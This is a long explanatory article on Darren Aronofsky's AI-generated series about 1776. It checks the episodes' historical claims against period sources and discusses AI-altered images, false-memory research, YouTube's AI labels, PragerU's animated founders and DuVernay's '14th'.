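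Actors' recordings have also become easier to use, because Omni Flash and Seedance 2.5 both accept audio as input, though a character's mouth may not follow the recording exactly. In May, Google DeepMind was holding back Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in an existing video while it worked out how to release the feature safely.

Some creators avoid noise removal for certain kinds of video. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) described people using Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, to write code that draws and animates a video. To alter a shot, they change a few lines of code, and everything else stays the same. The lettering comes from a font, so its spelling doesn't change. The method suits moving graphics and explanatory videos and would have handled Paine's title page easily, but it can't replace a video model for a shot of a lifelike Washington on Prospect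 Hill.

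## How accurate is the history in the episodes?

Some of George Washington's lines in "On This Day… 1776" come from his own letters and orders, so the writers clearly read original documents. But they moved those lines to other occasions, and they gave Benjamin Franklin a part in the origin of *Common Sense* that neither Thomas Paine nor his friend Benjamin Rush described. Primordial Soup calls the series "grounded in historical records", which is fair if it means real events and some real words in invented scenes, as in most historical drama, but misleading if viewers take it to mean that the scenes happened as shown.

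The scriptwriters are responsible for a misplaced speech or a meeting that could not have happened. The AI tools can add details nobody asked for, such as a hinge or a wall, but a person still chose to keep the shot.

### The flag and the king's speech

The first episode opens with George III telling Parliament that the colonies are in rebellion, then turns to Washington outside Boston, where his army was besieging the British. According to the summary in TheTVDB's *On This Day... 1776*, an online television database entry, Washington raises the flag on 1 January 1776 "in response to" the king's declaration.

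The US National Archives tells the usual version of the story on its blog. Washington had the Grand Union Flag hoisted on Prospect Hill, and the British in Boston, who had been reading a speech by the king, took it as a sign of surrender. The flag had thirteen red and white stripes, with the crosses of the British flag in the upper corner.

The story rests on three letters, which Ansoff (2006), in *The Flag on Prospect Hill*, set side by side.

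| Witness | Date of letter | What flew | When it went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 4 January | "the Union Flag" | Before the king's speech reached him |
| A British merchant captain | 17 January | "the Union Flag", after an earlier flag that was all red | After the Americans received the speech, which they burned |
| Lieutenant William Carter, British army | 26 January | "a union flag (above the continental with the thirteen stripes)" | Shortly after the Americans received the speech |

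The episode's date of 1 January is probably right. Washington wrote that the flag went up on the day that "gave being to the new army", and in his orders of 1 January he described the new army as beginning that day. The *Pennsylvania Packet*, a Philadelphia newspaper, gave the date as 2 January. Boston 1775's *Our advices conclude with the following anecdote* (2024) matches phrases to show that the newspaper's report borrowed heavily from Washington's letter to Joseph Reed, his former secretary, so the different date may just be Reed's mistake.

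The king's part in the story is more doubtful. Washington, who knew why his army had raised the flag, wrote that it was "in compliment to the United Colonies" and that the king's speech had not yet arrived. Both British witnesses thought the flag was a response to the speech, which supports the episode, but they were guessing at American motives from across the lines. The captain reached Boston only on 1 January, so he may not have seen the flag go up.

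According to the *Packet*, the British delivered the speech to the American lines at Roxbury, and the flag went up before copies reached headquarters in Cambridge. That would reconcile the accounts by explaining why observers in Boston saw the speech go out first. However, Boston 1775's *Joseph Reed's Third Source?* (2024) suggests that Reed, who knew the camp well, worked out this detail himself, in which case it is not independent evidence. The safest reading is that the flag marked the start of the new army and that the speech arrived at about the same time by coincidence. In the script, the speech prompts the flag-raising, probably because a king's threat and a general's defiant reply make a tidier story.

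The evidence for the surrender anecdote is even weaker. Washington heard it from one person who had left Boston, and in *Somerville*, Bell (2024) found nothing from inside the town to confirm it. Both British letter-writers understood the flag as defiance.

### Was it the Grand Union Flag?

Ansoff argued that the flag was the British Union Flag, with no stripes. All three witnesses wrote "union flag", which normally meant the British one. Colonists had flown it in protest for years, because they blamed Parliament and the king's ministers for their troubles while professing loyalty to the king. In 1774, the people of Taunton, Massachusetts, put one on a 112-foot pole with the words "Liberty" and "Union".

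The striped flag belonged to the new Continental Navy in Philadelphia, and none of Washington's letters to Congress from July to December 1775 mentions it. Ansoff also thought Washington's joke about a "signal of submission" made sense only if anyone would recognise the flag as British. Carter seems to describe two flags, one above the other. The lower one might have been a striped signal flag, since the Americans often flew signals from the hill.

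On this account, later writers created the familiar story. Richard Frothingham conflated the army's flag with the navy's in 1849, and the name came from a nineteenth-century author who miscopied the *Packet*'s "great Union Flag" as "grand". Ansoff traced the error to an 1872 book, but Bell found it in an 1852 magazine. Nobody on Prospect Hill is known to have called the flag the Grand Union Flag, the name Primordial Soup uses in its announcement.

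*Revisiting the Flag at Prospect Hill* (DeLear, 2014) defends the view that the flag had stripes. Its best evidence is that people at the time called the striped flag a "union flag" too, so Washington's words could mean either design. A bill from February 1776 lists "1 Union Flag 13 Stripes", and a 1775 report from New York describes a "Union Flag, with red field".

DeLear also reinterpreted Carter. Newspapers described the navy's colours as "striped under the Union", meaning that the stripes lay below the crosses on a single flag. Carter's "above" might likewise describe the layout of a single flag. A plain British flag would also have been a strange choice for an army fighting British troops, particularly on the day Washington told his men that their army was "entirely Continental".

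Some of the rebuttal is less persuasive. DeLear notes that many of Reed's letters to Washington have disappeared, and suggests that papers explaining the flag may have been lost with them. But the loss of the letters isn't evidence of what they said. DeLear concedes that there is no direct evidence Washington knew of the striped flag by 1 January. The joke doesn't settle much either. Ansoff thinks it works only with a British flag, while DeLear replies that a British flag would have made the misunderstanding too obvious to be funny.

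Carter's letter is the hardest evidence for Ansoff to explain. It would be odd for a British lieutenant to mention "the continental" and count its thirteen stripes if nobody in Boston had yet heard of the new flag. He may have learned the name in the weeks before he wrote, but some striped flag probably flew on the hill, either alone or beneath a British one. Most historians favour the striped flag, according to Bell, though DeLear reports that Whitney Smith, a leading flag scholar, found Ansoff's case persuasive. The series had to show one flag or the other, and its choice is defensible.

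### Washington's speech

The scene around the flag is much less well supported. Washington asks the men where they come from, and TIME singled out the pride with which someone answers "Delaware!" None of the three witnesses mentions a speech or a roll call, or even places Washington on the hill. Carter recorded thirteen guns and thirteen cheers.

Delaware is also a poor choice. New Englanders made up most of the army around Boston, with some companies of riflemen from Pennsylvania, Maryland and Virginia. Delaware's regiment was only forming that January, and it joined Washington in New York in the summer. One Delaware man might have enlisted with another colony's company, but the scene seems meant to show all thirteen colonies on a hill where most of them had few soldiers or none. TIME was also wrong to call the men "irregulars", since the flag celebrated their enlistment in a regular army.

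Johnston found two misplaced quotations. In the episode, Washington tells the troops that history may hold no other case of an army keeping its position while it disbands and recruits another. The line comes from his letter of 4 January to John Hancock, the president of Congress. In the New England Historical Society's text of the letter, a blank follows the words "for Six months together without". Historians take the missing word to be "powder", which Washington left out in case the British intercepted the letter. The scriptwriters cut both the "without" and the blank, turning a guarded admission that the army had almost no gunpowder into a boast to encourage the troops.

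Washington also declares in the episode, "We are now the troops of the United Colonies of North America!" That line comes from his orders of 4 July 1775, six months earlier. The American Battlefield Trust's *General Orders* gives the original wording, which has "They" instead of "We" and "United Provinces" instead of "United Colonies". Johnston noticed that the episode's captions also have "Provinces", so the script may have had the right word until someone changed it at the recording. The change does little harm, since Washington used "United Colonies" in his letter about the flag.

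Johnston treats these lines as factual errors, which seems too harsh. Dramatists often turn letters into dialogue, and these lines show that the writers had done some reading. Oddly, they had a better text available. Washington's orders to these soldiers that day, 1 January, warn that an army without discipline is "no better than a Commission'd Mob".

### Did Franklin persuade Paine to write "Common Sense"?

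TIME wrote that Franklin "recruits" the newly arrived Paine in the second episode. The New Republic described the scene as the two men's first meeting.

The dates rule this out if the scene takes place in Philadelphia. Paine landed there on 30 November 1774 with a letter of introduction that Franklin had given him in London. Franklin was still in London and didn't reach Philadelphia until 5 May 1775. They could have first met in London, but then the scene's subject would be wrong. At the time, Paine planned to teach in a school or give private geography lessons, according to Rush's autobiography, as quoted in the Declaration Resources Project's *Delegate Discussions*.

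Paine published his own account in 1777. He wrote that in October 1775 Franklin had offered him materials for a history of the conflict and hoped to see the first volume the following spring. By then, Paine had outlined *Common Sense* and nearly finished its first part. He decided to surprise Franklin, so he kept the work secret and sent him one of the first printed copies.

Rush, a Philadelphia doctor, claimed more of the credit for himself. He met Paine in the printer Robert Aitken's shop and urged him to write a pamphlet on why the colonies should separate from Britain, according to the American Philosophical Society's *Common Sense Revealed*. Paine then brought Rush each part as he finished it. In a letter quoted by Boston 1775 (2009), Rush recalled that Paine wanted to call the pamphlet "Plain Truth" until Rush suggested "Common Sense", and that Rush also found Robert Bell to print it.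 He wrote that Franklin added nothing to the text.

Both men had reasons to flatter themselves. Paine was writing only two years after the events, but he would naturally prefer the idea to have been his own. Rush wrote as an old man, more than thirty years later, about a pamphlet that had become famous. Rush implies that Franklin saw the text before it was printed, and Paine denies it. But neither man wrote that Franklin proposed *Common Sense*.

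The scene still has some basis in fact. Franklin helped Paine get to America and asked him to write about the quarrel with Britain. The script seems to have combined the introduction in London with the request of October 1775, and replaced the history Franklin wanted with the pamphlet Paine wrote. A scene set in October, with Franklin offering his papers while Paine hides a half-finished manuscript, would have been closer to the record.

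The episode's title uses the traditional date for the first edition, 10 January. The Adverts 250 Project's *What was advertised in a revolutionary American newspaper 250 years ago today?* (2026) puts it on 9 January, so the title may be off by a day.

### Hinges, siding and old paper

Johnston also complained that Washington walks out of a house with what look like modern hinges and vinyl siding. Tangermann's *Darren Aronofsky’s AI-Generated Show Contains Garbled Neural Gore* quotes a viewer who made the same joke about the siding.

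Vinyl siding is a twentieth-century product made to imitate clapboards, the overlapping wooden boards that covered many houses in colonial New England, including Washington's headquarters in Cambridge. Rows of pale horizontal boards are therefore correct for the period, though boards that are too smooth and too regular would suggest vinyl. Door hinges in the 1770s were commonly long iron straps or H-shaped plates fixed to the door's surface, whereas a modern hinge is mostly hidden in the door's edge. Both complaints are plausible, and Johnston wrote only that the details looked modern.

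Mateusz Fafinski, the historian who noticed the garbled title page of *Common Sense*, also pointed out that the pamphlets are already stained with age as they come off the press. The AI may have copied the old paper from photographs of surviving pamphlets, which are about 250 years old, or an artist may have asked for worn paper because it looks historical. The finished shot doesn't show which happened. Tangermann added that people on a distant hill would be more than 12 feet tall, judging by a nearby building, and that the characters' teeth are too white for the eighteenth century.

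None of this changes what a viewer learns about the Revolution, but it does show how using a video model differs from ordinary production. In an ordinary production, someone has to find or build each door and can ask a historian which hinges to use. A video model generates a door without anyone requesting it, so the team can only correct the hinges afterwards, if someone knows enough to spot the mistake.

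### The guns of Ticonderoga

The third episode is more accurate, at least in outline. In the winter of 1775–76, Henry Knox, a Boston bookseller in his twenties, brought about 60 guns from Fort Ticonderoga in northern New York to the American army outside Boston. The Americans had captured the fort from the British in May 1775.

TheTVDB's summary describes Knox crossing "more than 300 miles of snow and ice". The usual figure is about 300 miles, and the first stage was by boat, down Lake George. Knox also needed snow, because his sledges could hardly move without it, and he lost time waiting for it to fall. The episode's date, 26 January, is reasonable, because John Adams saw the guns at Framingham, about 20 miles west of Boston, on the 25th.

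The fifth episode, "Massacre Day", continues the story less accurately, if the summary reflects what is on screen. Knox leads a mission on 5 March to put the guns on Dorchester Heights, overlooking Boston. In fact, General John Thomas commanded the force that occupied the heights, and his men went up on the evening of 4 March and worked through the night. Knox ran the artillery, including the guns that fired on Boston from elsewhere to distract the British. The episode has the right date for the anniversary of the Boston Massacre, which took place on 5 March 1770.

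### Who is in the foreground?

Defector described the series as a parade of white men, with Indigenous and African people "sprinkled in the background like extras". The reviewer acknowledged that films about the period have long done the same. Black men had fought around Boston since the start of the war, so including a Black soldier is accurate, even if only in the background.

The criticism is still strong, because the documents behind the first episode contain other stories it could have told. On 31 December 1775, the day before the flag went up, Washington told Hancock that he was reversing his ban on free Black men serving in the army (Washington, in *Letter from George Washington to John Hancock*). That decision was highly relevant to an episode in which he asks his new soldiers who they are and where they come from. Phillis Wheatley, the Black poet who had been enslaved in Boston,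 wrote a poem in praise of Washington, and he sent it to Reed, the friend to whom he also described the flag.

The choice of anniversaries also matters. On 1 January 1776, the date of the first episode, Norfolk, Virginia, began to burn. All 1,333 of its buildings were eventually destroyed, according to The American Scholar's *Patriot Acts*. Americans blamed Lord Dunmore, the royal governor, who had been freeing and arming people enslaved by his opponents. But a 1777 investigation by Virginia's revolutionaries found that their own soldiers had caused 96 percent of the damage. The series could have begun with the fire, and would then have had to explain why many Black Virginians saw the British as liberators.

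People decided whose story each episode tells, though the model may fill a crowd with whatever faces it produces most readily. Defector's list of later episode titles includes one about ordinary men forced into the king's war, so the writers looked beyond famous leaders at least once.

### Conventional films make mistakes too

Johnston recommended Ken Burns's documentary *The American Revolution* (PBS, 2025) as the accurate alternative, since it had historians as advisers and well-known actors reading real quotations. Burns had 12 hours and $30 million, but *Patriot Acts*, by the journalist Andrew Lawler, still found a good deal wrong with the documentary. It leaves out the burning of Norfolk. It has Dunmore fleeing "back to sea" after a defeat in December 1775, but his fleet stayed in Norfolk's harbour for nearly six months. It also praises Washington for letting Black men re-enlist without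 explaining that he did so after hearing that Dunmore was recruiting them. Lawler has written a book about Dunmore and has a case to make, but he supports it with specific evidence.

He did credit Burns for including many women, African Americans and Indigenous people, and this is where the two productions differ most. They also differ in how they checked their facts. In *Working with Documentary Masters* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2025), one of Burns's advisers recalled that historians commented on drafts up to the final sound mixes, when images and wording still needed changes. The announcement of "On This Day… 1776" mentions no historian. An adviser might not have settled the argument over the flag, but would very likely have questioned Franklin's presence in Philadelphia in 1774, when he was living in London.

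### A "fragile experiment"

Primordial Soup said it aimed to present the Revolution as "a fragile experiment" rather than "a foregone conclusion". That view is historically sound, because in January 1776 Washington was short of gunpowder and money, his soldiers' enlistments had just run out, and Congress had not yet declared independence.

"Dreams of Doubt", the fourth episode, serves the aim best. It shows Washington on the eve of his forty-fourth birthday, afraid of what he would lose if he failed. The dreams are invented, but Washington did confide these doubts to Reed in unusually frank letters. Reed kept them out of the newspapers. *Joseph Reed’s Third Source?* suggests that Reed himself assured Philadelphia's readers that the troops were "in good health and spirits". The episode shows the doubts that Reed hid from the public, while "The Flag" turns a worried letter into a rousing speech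 and so conceals the worry, roughly as Reed did.

The episode "Common Sense" fits the aim badly. Many people tried to refute Paine's pamphlet, which makes the unthinkable "irrefutable" in TheTVDB's summary. Robert Bell, who had published *Common Sense*, soon published a reply that called independence "Ruinous, Delusive, and impracticable". Its title, *Plain Truth*, was the one Paine had first wanted for his own pamphlet. As late as April, the New Hampshire delegate William Whipple was only hoping that the northern colonies would come to agree with Paine.

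The New Republic's reviewer found more fragility in HBO's *John Adams* (2008), which is full of rotting teeth, smallpox and amputations, and shows how easily any of these people could have died. A five-minute film has less room for that, but it could have used the flag to convey the fragility. Whichever version flew on Prospect Hill, it bore the crosses of the British flag, over an army that was fighting the king's soldiers but had not yet renounced the king. On 2 January Stephen Moylan, one of Washington's aides, wrote to Reed in frustration, asking whether Congress would ever declare the break with Britain that the king insisted it had already made.

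## What happens when AI makes lifelike pictures of the past?

Few viewers will mistake a video of George Washington for real footage, because he died 40 years before photography became practical. They are more likely to remember an invented detail, such as his roll call on Prospect Hill, and forget that it came from a drama. One experiment on AI-altered pictures suggests this is worth worrying about, but it tested something rather different.

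Artists have long invented scenes from history. Emanuel Leutze painted *Washington Crossing the Delaware* about 75 years after the event and included a flag that Congress had not yet adopted when Washington crossed. John Trumbull's *Declaration of Independence* shows the drafting committee presenting its text, though many people think it shows the signing.

Sponsored shorts about the Revolution aren't new either. In 404 Media's *White House Partners With PragerU to Make AI-Slopified Founding Fathers*, the historian Seth Cotlar recalled the "Bicentennial minutes", which Shell sponsored on American television in 1975 and 1976. They won an Emmy, though one critic called them "so insubstantial as to be almost meaningless".

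This is a good reply to people who object to any invented historical scene, but it is less convincing as a reply to people who object to lifelike ones. Brushstrokes remind viewers that somebody painted the picture, and a familiar actor's face reminds them that they are watching a performance. A photorealistic Washington with an unknown actor's voice gives viewers neither reminder.

### What has changed

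The most obvious change is that AI video looks more realistic. In October 2025, the visual artist kyt janae told NPR (2025) that crowds are hard for AI because every person in them moves independently and has a different face, hat and shirt. But she thought Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 were getting good, and expected that within about a year it would be much harder to tell what was real. The waxy faces in the early episodes of "On This Day… 1776" gave viewers a clue that the footage was AI-made, but the newest models have mostly eliminated that flaw.

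AI also makes such scenes cheaper. In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the directors of the Alliance, a group of people who find and verify historical material for documentaries, argue that AI pictures pose the same problem as re-enactments but are riskier because they take so little time and money. This applies less to Aronofsky's series, with its writers, actors and weeks of work per episode, than to people who generate historical pictures in bulk.

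The Auschwitz Memorial has repeatedly warned the public about AI-made "historical photos" of the camp. "No such photo was ever taken," it wrote about one in July 2026, according to Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026). These fakes are more dangerous than a video of 1776 because cameras existed in the 1940s, which makes the pictures believable, and because they circulate alongside real photographs that are evidence of a crime.

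The alliance's directors also worry that if one film presents a generated picture as real, other films and websites can copy it, and the mistake may become impossible to remove from the historical record. Even an honest production can cause this, because someone could put a still of Washington on Prospect Hill from the series in a school presentation without the title, the credits or any mention of AI.

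### What an experiment found about memory

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI-altered pictures change what people remember. In the study, 200 American adults aged 20 to 73 spent two minutes looking through 24 photographs, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They then saw a second set of pictures, which differed between four groups of about 50 people.

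One group saw the original photographs again. Another saw a set in which researchers had used AI to change 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI videos made from either the original or the edited photographs. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs, with "unsure" as an option. The results below are for the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

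| What the group saw second | False memories (out of 12) | Correct memories (out of 12) | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.3 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

People who saw videos of edited photographs had about twice as many false memories as people who saw only the originals, a difference of about 2.4 per person. They were also more confident in their false memories.

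Most of this came from editing the photographs rather than animating them. Turning unedited photographs into videos produced no significant increase in false memories. Turning edited ones into videos raised the average from 3.8 to 4.6, which the paper doesn't list as a significant difference either, but it did significantly reduce correct memories.

The pattern also held for the documentary and archive pictures, the category closest to a historical film, though there were only four of them. People who distrusted official information and the media didn't make significantly fewer mistakes. Younger adults made slightly more mistakes, roughly one for every 30 years' difference in age.

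The study's design may exaggerate the lasting effect. Participants saw two very similar sets of pictures within minutes of each other and then had to say which details belonged to the first. Some may simply have mixed up the sets. A test a week later would better show whether participants still remembered the false details as real.

### Do the results apply to 1776?

The photograph study applies only partly to the series. Every participant had seen the original photograph, so they had a true memory for the altered version to distort. Nobody alive saw the flag go up on Prospect Hill, and people's ideas about it come from school, books, paintings and other films. An episode can distort those ideas, but not a memory of having been there.

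Older research reviewed by Pataranutaporn and colleagues is closer in one respect, because it involved events that never took place. In one study, half of the participants developed full or partial memories of an invented childhood event after seeing a fake photograph of it. A picture can therefore help create a false memory. But the researchers also led the participants through imagery exercises over three interviews, and the event was supposedly part of their own lives.

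The effect could be stronger or weaker for the Revolution than it was in the experiment. Viewers who have never seen a picture of Henry Knox's journey from Ticonderoga have nothing to compare the invented one with. But they also know that writers made up dialogue and that nobody filmed the journey, so they may distrust the whole scene.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving people an accurate written account of the flag-raising, showing half of them the episode, and asking everyone a week later what Washington did. If those who watched it were much more likely to mention a speech, that would be good evidence that such films can give viewers false beliefs about history.

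### What does YouTube's label tell viewers?

YouTube labels the episodes "altered or synthetic content" under a rule it introduced in 2024. The rule applied to realistic material, which YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* defined as content "a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene, or event".

YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* required creators to disclose three kinds of realistic material: a real person appearing to say or do something they didn't, altered footage of a real event or place, and a realistic scene that never occurred. An episode in which a lifelike Washington gives an invented speech fits the rule well. The tenth episode, in the style of Japanese animation, probably doesn't need disclosure, because YouTube exempts content that is clearly unrealistic or animated. It also exempts scripts written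 with AI, so viewers can't tell from the label whether a chatbot helped with the dialogue.

The label describes how the pictures were made, but viewers could easily mistake it for a judgement on the accuracy of the history. An accurate AI scene of Knox's sledges would get the same label as the invented scene of Franklin recruiting Paine. A costume drama with the same mistakes would get no label, because it was filmed with actors.

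When the series launched, most of YouTube's AI labels appeared only in the expanded description, which The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* called a place "where most viewers never look". YouTube also had a more prominent label for sensitive subjects, such as elections, health and ongoing conflicts, but it didn't list history among its examples.

In May 2026, YouTube moved the label for photorealistic AI content to just below the video player, as it announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. On Shorts, its short vertical videos, the label now appears over the picture. YouTube also began detecting photorealistic AI content automatically, in case creators don't disclose it. Creators can usually contest a label, but not if they used YouTube's own AI tools, such as Veo, or if the file contains a standard record of its origin that marks it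 as fully AI-generated.

Under YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, any label for animated or unrealistic content still appears in the expanded description. Two episodes of the same series could therefore have labels in different places if their visual styles differ. The label is on YouTube's page, not in the video file, so it disappears when someone copies a clip to another site.

The memory experiment gives some reason to doubt that labels do much to prevent false memories. All four groups saw the words "AI-enhanced image", and the researchers had told them to expect filtered versions of the photographs. The edited pictures still produced more false memories. The researchers concluded that a passive label may not be enough, and suggested prompting people to stop and consider whether a picture is accurate.

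But nobody in the experiment saw the pictures without a label, so it can't show how many false memories the label prevented. YouTube's wording is also clearer than "enhanced", a mild word that might make people expect brighter colours more than an extra military vehicle.

### The Founders Museum

The White House put AI-animated founders on display in the summer of 2025, about seven months before Aronofsky's series began. It worked with PragerU, a conservative non-profit that makes short educational videos and isn't an accredited university. Their Founders Museum, near the White House, has 82 paintings, including portraits of all 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence, according to NPR (2025). It also has more than 40 AI-generated videos in which historical figures tell their own stories.

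PragerU later put AI-made founders in touring trucks. 404 Media's *I Visited the ‘Freedom Truck’ to Meet PragerU’s AI Slop Founders* reported that six trucks, aimed mainly at children, were to travel through 48 states. In one of them, an AI Washington speaks from a floor-to-ceiling screen in an ornate frame, like a painting come to life. The memory experiment included nobody under 20, so it provides no direct evidence about children.

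These videos are probably not realistic enough to fool anyone. In some, the mouths move almost independently of the faces, and 404 Media got a more convincing John Adams by giving a painting of him to Veo 3. The founders' words are a bigger problem. Adams says that facts don't care about feelings, a catchphrase of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, who presents videos for PragerU. The real Adams told a Boston jury in 1770 that "facts are stubborn things". The modern line is close enough to his real views that a child could easily believe he said it.

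Brendan Gillis, who directs teaching and learning at the American Historical Association, objected that viewers can't always tell which words come from historical documents and which from a scriptwriter. PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, replied that the portrayals were "careful interpretations" grounded in letters, speeches and other writings of the period. Primordial Soup makes almost the same claim for its series. In both cases, knowing that a script draws on real letters doesn't help viewers pick out the real lines.

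Historians also criticised what the museum left out. Karin Wulf of Brown University told NPR that the video of the writer Mercy Otis Warren gives her bland lines about patriotism and liberty. The real Warren was far sharper, and in writing about the convention of 1787 she compared America to a "restless, vigorous, luxurious youth" who had left parental authority too early. Cotlar noted that the people in the videos were almost all white men, and that even older conservative accounts would have included Phillis Wheatley. She does appear in the trucks, but 404 Media found that her story focuses on her praise of America rather than on how she was brought to the country.

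The White House argued that AI makes history engaging for Americans across the country. RedState's *The Founders Museum Is an Inspired Addition* (2025) praised the animations for challenging viewers to carry liberty forward. A talking portrait may well interest a child who would walk past a silent one. But then the words it speaks matter more, because the video may be all the child ever hears from Warren.

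The videos end with the White House's logo and a note that the partnership isn't a government endorsement of PragerU. The note doesn't help viewers tell real quotations from invented lines, though it may protect the government. The logo gives the words more authority than they would have in an ordinary YouTube drama.

### Ava DuVernay's "14th"

Ava DuVernay's documentary "14th" is about the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees citizenship to nearly everyone born in the United States. In *Ava DuVernay on the battle over birthright citizenship and her new documentary* (Coyle, 2026), she says she interviewed about 150 people for the film. It opened in cinemas before reaching Netflix on 4 December 2026.

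The film uses AI to animate photographs of Black Americans from the decades after slavery. According to a review quoted by Token Runner, the people in them "blink, laugh, and fidget". DuVernay started with photographs of the people on screen and altered them, while Aronofsky and PragerU had no photographs of their subjects.

Ava DuVernay defended her film's use of AI in an interview quoted in The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026). She said her team animated public-domain photographs and didn't fabricate a person, make an avatar or imitate anybody's voice. She also said viewers had told her that the animation brought them closer to the period. She encouraged people to watch the film and decide for themselves.

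The point about voices is strong, because nobody in the photographs expresses an opinion they never held, whereas PragerU's Adams may. The experiment also gives her a little support, since videos made from unedited photographs didn't significantly increase false memories. But its questions weren't designed to detect gestures the video model had added. Public domain status concerns copyright, so it doesn't answer objections about accuracy or consent.

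In *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest* (The A.V. Club, 2026), Monica Castillo found the animated dead in DuVernay's film "ghoulish". She thought animating the photographs was condescending because it implied that people won't look at a picture unless it moves. She argued that DuVernay could have left the photographs alone or hired actors to stage the scenes, most of which show Black social clubs and schools.

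According to Token Runner, Searles (2026) wrote in *14th review* that the animation in Ava DuVernay's documentary *14th* served no real narrative purpose and failed to respect the people in the pictures. Token Runner also quotes another critic, who complained that those people can't consent to a model making them smile. The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* (2026) gave the film a C-minus.

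Actors would have invented the laughs and fidgets too, but the audience would have seen an actor laughing. The film attributes the laugh to a particular person, who may have chosen to look solemn for the camera. This also makes consent a bigger issue here than in a drama about Washington, a public figure whom artists have portrayed for more than two centuries. Many of the people in this film may have left only one photograph.

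### What documentary makers recommend

The Archival Producers Alliance published its guidelines in September 2024. According to Howzell's *Archival Producers Alliance*, Stephanie Jenkins, one of the group's directors, had discovered that producers were already using AI to make false historical footage with little or no disclosure.

Turning a photograph into a moving image could wrongly suggest that a film camera was present. This warning applies directly to "14th". It matters more for the late nineteenth century than for 1776 because film cameras appeared in the 1890s, so a viewer could reasonably wonder whether somebody had filmed these people.

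The alliance strongly advises filmmakers to tell the audience when they use generative AI, through captions, a watermark, narration or a statement at the start. In October 2026, Token Runner checked reviews, the trailer and press notes for "14th" and found no mention of such a label on the animated shots. DuVernay has been open about the AI in interviews, but that doesn't help Netflix viewers who haven't seen them.

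Photographs allow an even better form of disclosure. Google's project with the Harley-Davidson Museum lets viewers switch between the AI video and the original picture. A drama about 1776 has no original picture to show, but the studio could link each episode to the documents it draws on. Viewers of "The Flag" could then read Washington's letter and see that it doesn't mention a speech.

The alliance's guidelines accept AI as a way to tell the stories of people missing from the historical record, which is a better reason to use it than to make more close-ups of Franklin. Black soldiers in the army outside Boston would be good subjects. But the alliance also warns that most archives haven't been digitised, so AI models learn from an incomplete record. The models are likely to be least reliable about the people this use would help most.

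The alliance also recommends that productions keep a list of every AI-generated element, with the prompt, the software version and the date. Primordial Soup could answer many of the open questions about its series, including which video models it used, by publishing a list like that, but nothing requires it to. The alliance hoped that funders, broadcasters and festivals would adopt its principles, but a sponsored series on YouTube can reach its audience without any of those organizations.

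## How did critics and viewers respond, and why?

Almost every critic who reviewed the first episodes of "On This Day… 1776" disliked them, and so did most people who commented online. Some couldn't stand the faces, some thought the writing and editing were bad, and some objected to anyone making films with AI. A better video model could fix the faces and a better editor could slow the cutting, but neither change would satisfy those who object to AI films altogether.

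Most of the reviews appeared within days of the launch, when critics had only a trailer and two episodes, which Kotaku put at eight minutes in total. The reviews are good evidence of how the launch was received, but much weaker evidence about the eight episodes that followed by the end of June.

### "Ugly as sin"

Stuart Heritage of The Guardian called the series "ugly as sin" and wrote that everybody involved should be ashamed. Landymore's *The Reviews are in on Darren Aronofsky’s AI-Generated Show* collected this and other reviews and largely agreed with them. Gizmodo's review, *Darren Aronofsky’s New AI Series About the Revolutionary War Looks Like Dogshit*, called it "low-effort AI slop". CNET's *Darren Aronofsky, Your AI Slop Is Ruining American History* noted that Aronofsky had founded his studio to create a "new cinematic grammar", and judged the series a bad start. Kotaku's reviewer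 thought people's faces seemed to melt even when they weren't moving.

Two critics compared the faces with those in much older films. The A.V. Club's critic thought Benjamin Franklin looked like a character from *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001), and The New Republic's mentioned *The Polar Express* (2004). Both films used conventional computer animation, and many viewers found their characters eerie at the time. This effect is called the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost but not quite human. TechRadar reported that some people thought the series fell into the uncanny valley too. So at least part of the revulsion probably has nothing to do with AI, and Washington's face would bother people even if an animator had built it by hand.

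"Low-effort" is the least fair of the insults, since each episode took weeks by the production's own account, though that work doesn't make the waxy faces look any better.

Angie Han of The Hollywood Reporter, whom Landymore quotes at length, saw the series as a well-funded, apparently good-faith attempt to show AI helping human artists. She found it depressing that a project led by a visionary filmmaker and backed by Google and Salesforce would "barely pass muster" as illustrations for a high-school history lesson. If this was the best anyone could do, she thought, AI in film must have a more fundamental problem than its technical limits.

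Two short episodes are weak evidence for Han's conclusion. The size of Salesforce's contribution isn't public, so the backing may have been less generous than she assumed. And one small studio's first attempts don't show the best that others could do with the same tools. Still, her argument makes it harder to blame the result on amateurs, which is the usual excuse for bad AI video and was roughly Aronofsky's own explanation of slop.

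### The writing and editing

The New Republic's critic thought that saying the series "looks like garbage" would be a weak complaint on its own, and was more bothered by a failure of imagination. Most of the critic's examples would be flaws in a film made with any tool.

The episodes move so fast that nearly every line of dialogue has to explain the plot. The picture jumps from tightening ropes to shouting mouths to hands on musty books, often without much rhythm, and there are so few wide shots that viewers rarely know where anyone is. When an episode does slow down for a conversation, as it does with Franklin and Thomas Paine, the critic found it staged, written and acted like a cutscene, a short film between the playable parts of a video game. The A.V. Club made the same comparison. Each important new character gets a caption and a thump on the soundtrack, which reminded The New Republic's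 critic of *Kill Bill* and of the showy style that many directors borrowed from Quentin Tarantino in the late 1990s.

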